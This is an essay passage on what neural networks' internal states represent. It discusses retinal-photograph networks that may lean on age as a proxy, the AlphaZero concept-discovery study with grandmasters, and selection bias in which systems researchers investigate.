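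The networks that predict sex from retinal photographs have a better record than the X-ray networks, so it is reasonable to rely on them for healthy eyes. Little is at stake, because doctors don't need a photograph to find out a patient's sex. Not knowing what the internal states refer to matters more when such networks predict something doctors can't easily check. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events over the next five years. It scored 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. But age alone scored 0.66, and their networks could estimate age from a photograph to within about three years on average. The network could therefore have got most of its score by recognising older eyes, without detecting any damage to the blood vessels.

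### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it won 155 games and lost six against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for concepts that people didn't have.

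Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Take the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and compare it with worse ones.
2. Find a direction in the network's activity on which the preferred continuation scores at least as high at every step, using as few numbers as possible. This direction is a candidate concept.
3. Collect other positions in which the same direction separates good continuations from worse ones, and use them as puzzles.
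4. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the puzzles, and keep the concept only if that version gets better at the rest.
5. Discard the concept if patterns from human games can reproduce it as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games can.

The fourth step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the fifth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 out of every 1,000.

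Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) and, after studying its solutions, in 24 of 51 new ones (47 per cent). Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The new puzzles may have been easier, and studying the solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who had studied unrelated puzzles.

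The concepts are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move looks minor, but it exposes Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't moved. Schut and colleagues can explain this position, but they admit it isn't clear what the position has in common with the other puzzles for the same concept.

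The network does seem to use such directions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that strengthening one improved the network's play on matching puzzles. Evidence from a different chess network also suggests that strong play can involve unfamiliar states. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues identified human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in that network's early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. But the deeper layers might hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

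So people may have learned to use a concept from examples before anyone could state what it refers to. This shouldn't change how we judge AlphaZero's play. The rules of chess define success, they don't change between training and use, and the program already had a winning record. The grandmasters' lessons couldn't have added to that evidence, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only when it matched AlphaZero's.

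### Systems that nobody investigated

Researchers studied these systems because something about them attracted attention, so the cases can't show how often successful systems rely on proxies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 successful systems do, and researchers investigate 50 of those because they behave oddly, but only 50 of the other 900. Half of the investigated systems would then rely on a proxy, compared with 10 per cent of all successful systems. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers have no reason to investigate a system whose proxy hasn't caused trouble yet.

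People's expectations also affect which errors they find. Doctors questioned the asthma result because it contradicted what they knew. If the records had led the model to exaggerate a risk that doctors already believed in, they would probably have accepted the result. Even when someone notices a slight difference in sharpness, it is harder to recognise as irrelevant than a pen mark or an X-ray marker.

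None of these cases can show that a successful system's states refer to nothing, either. If some state in the retinal networks had no referent, the search for one would have looked much the same so far.
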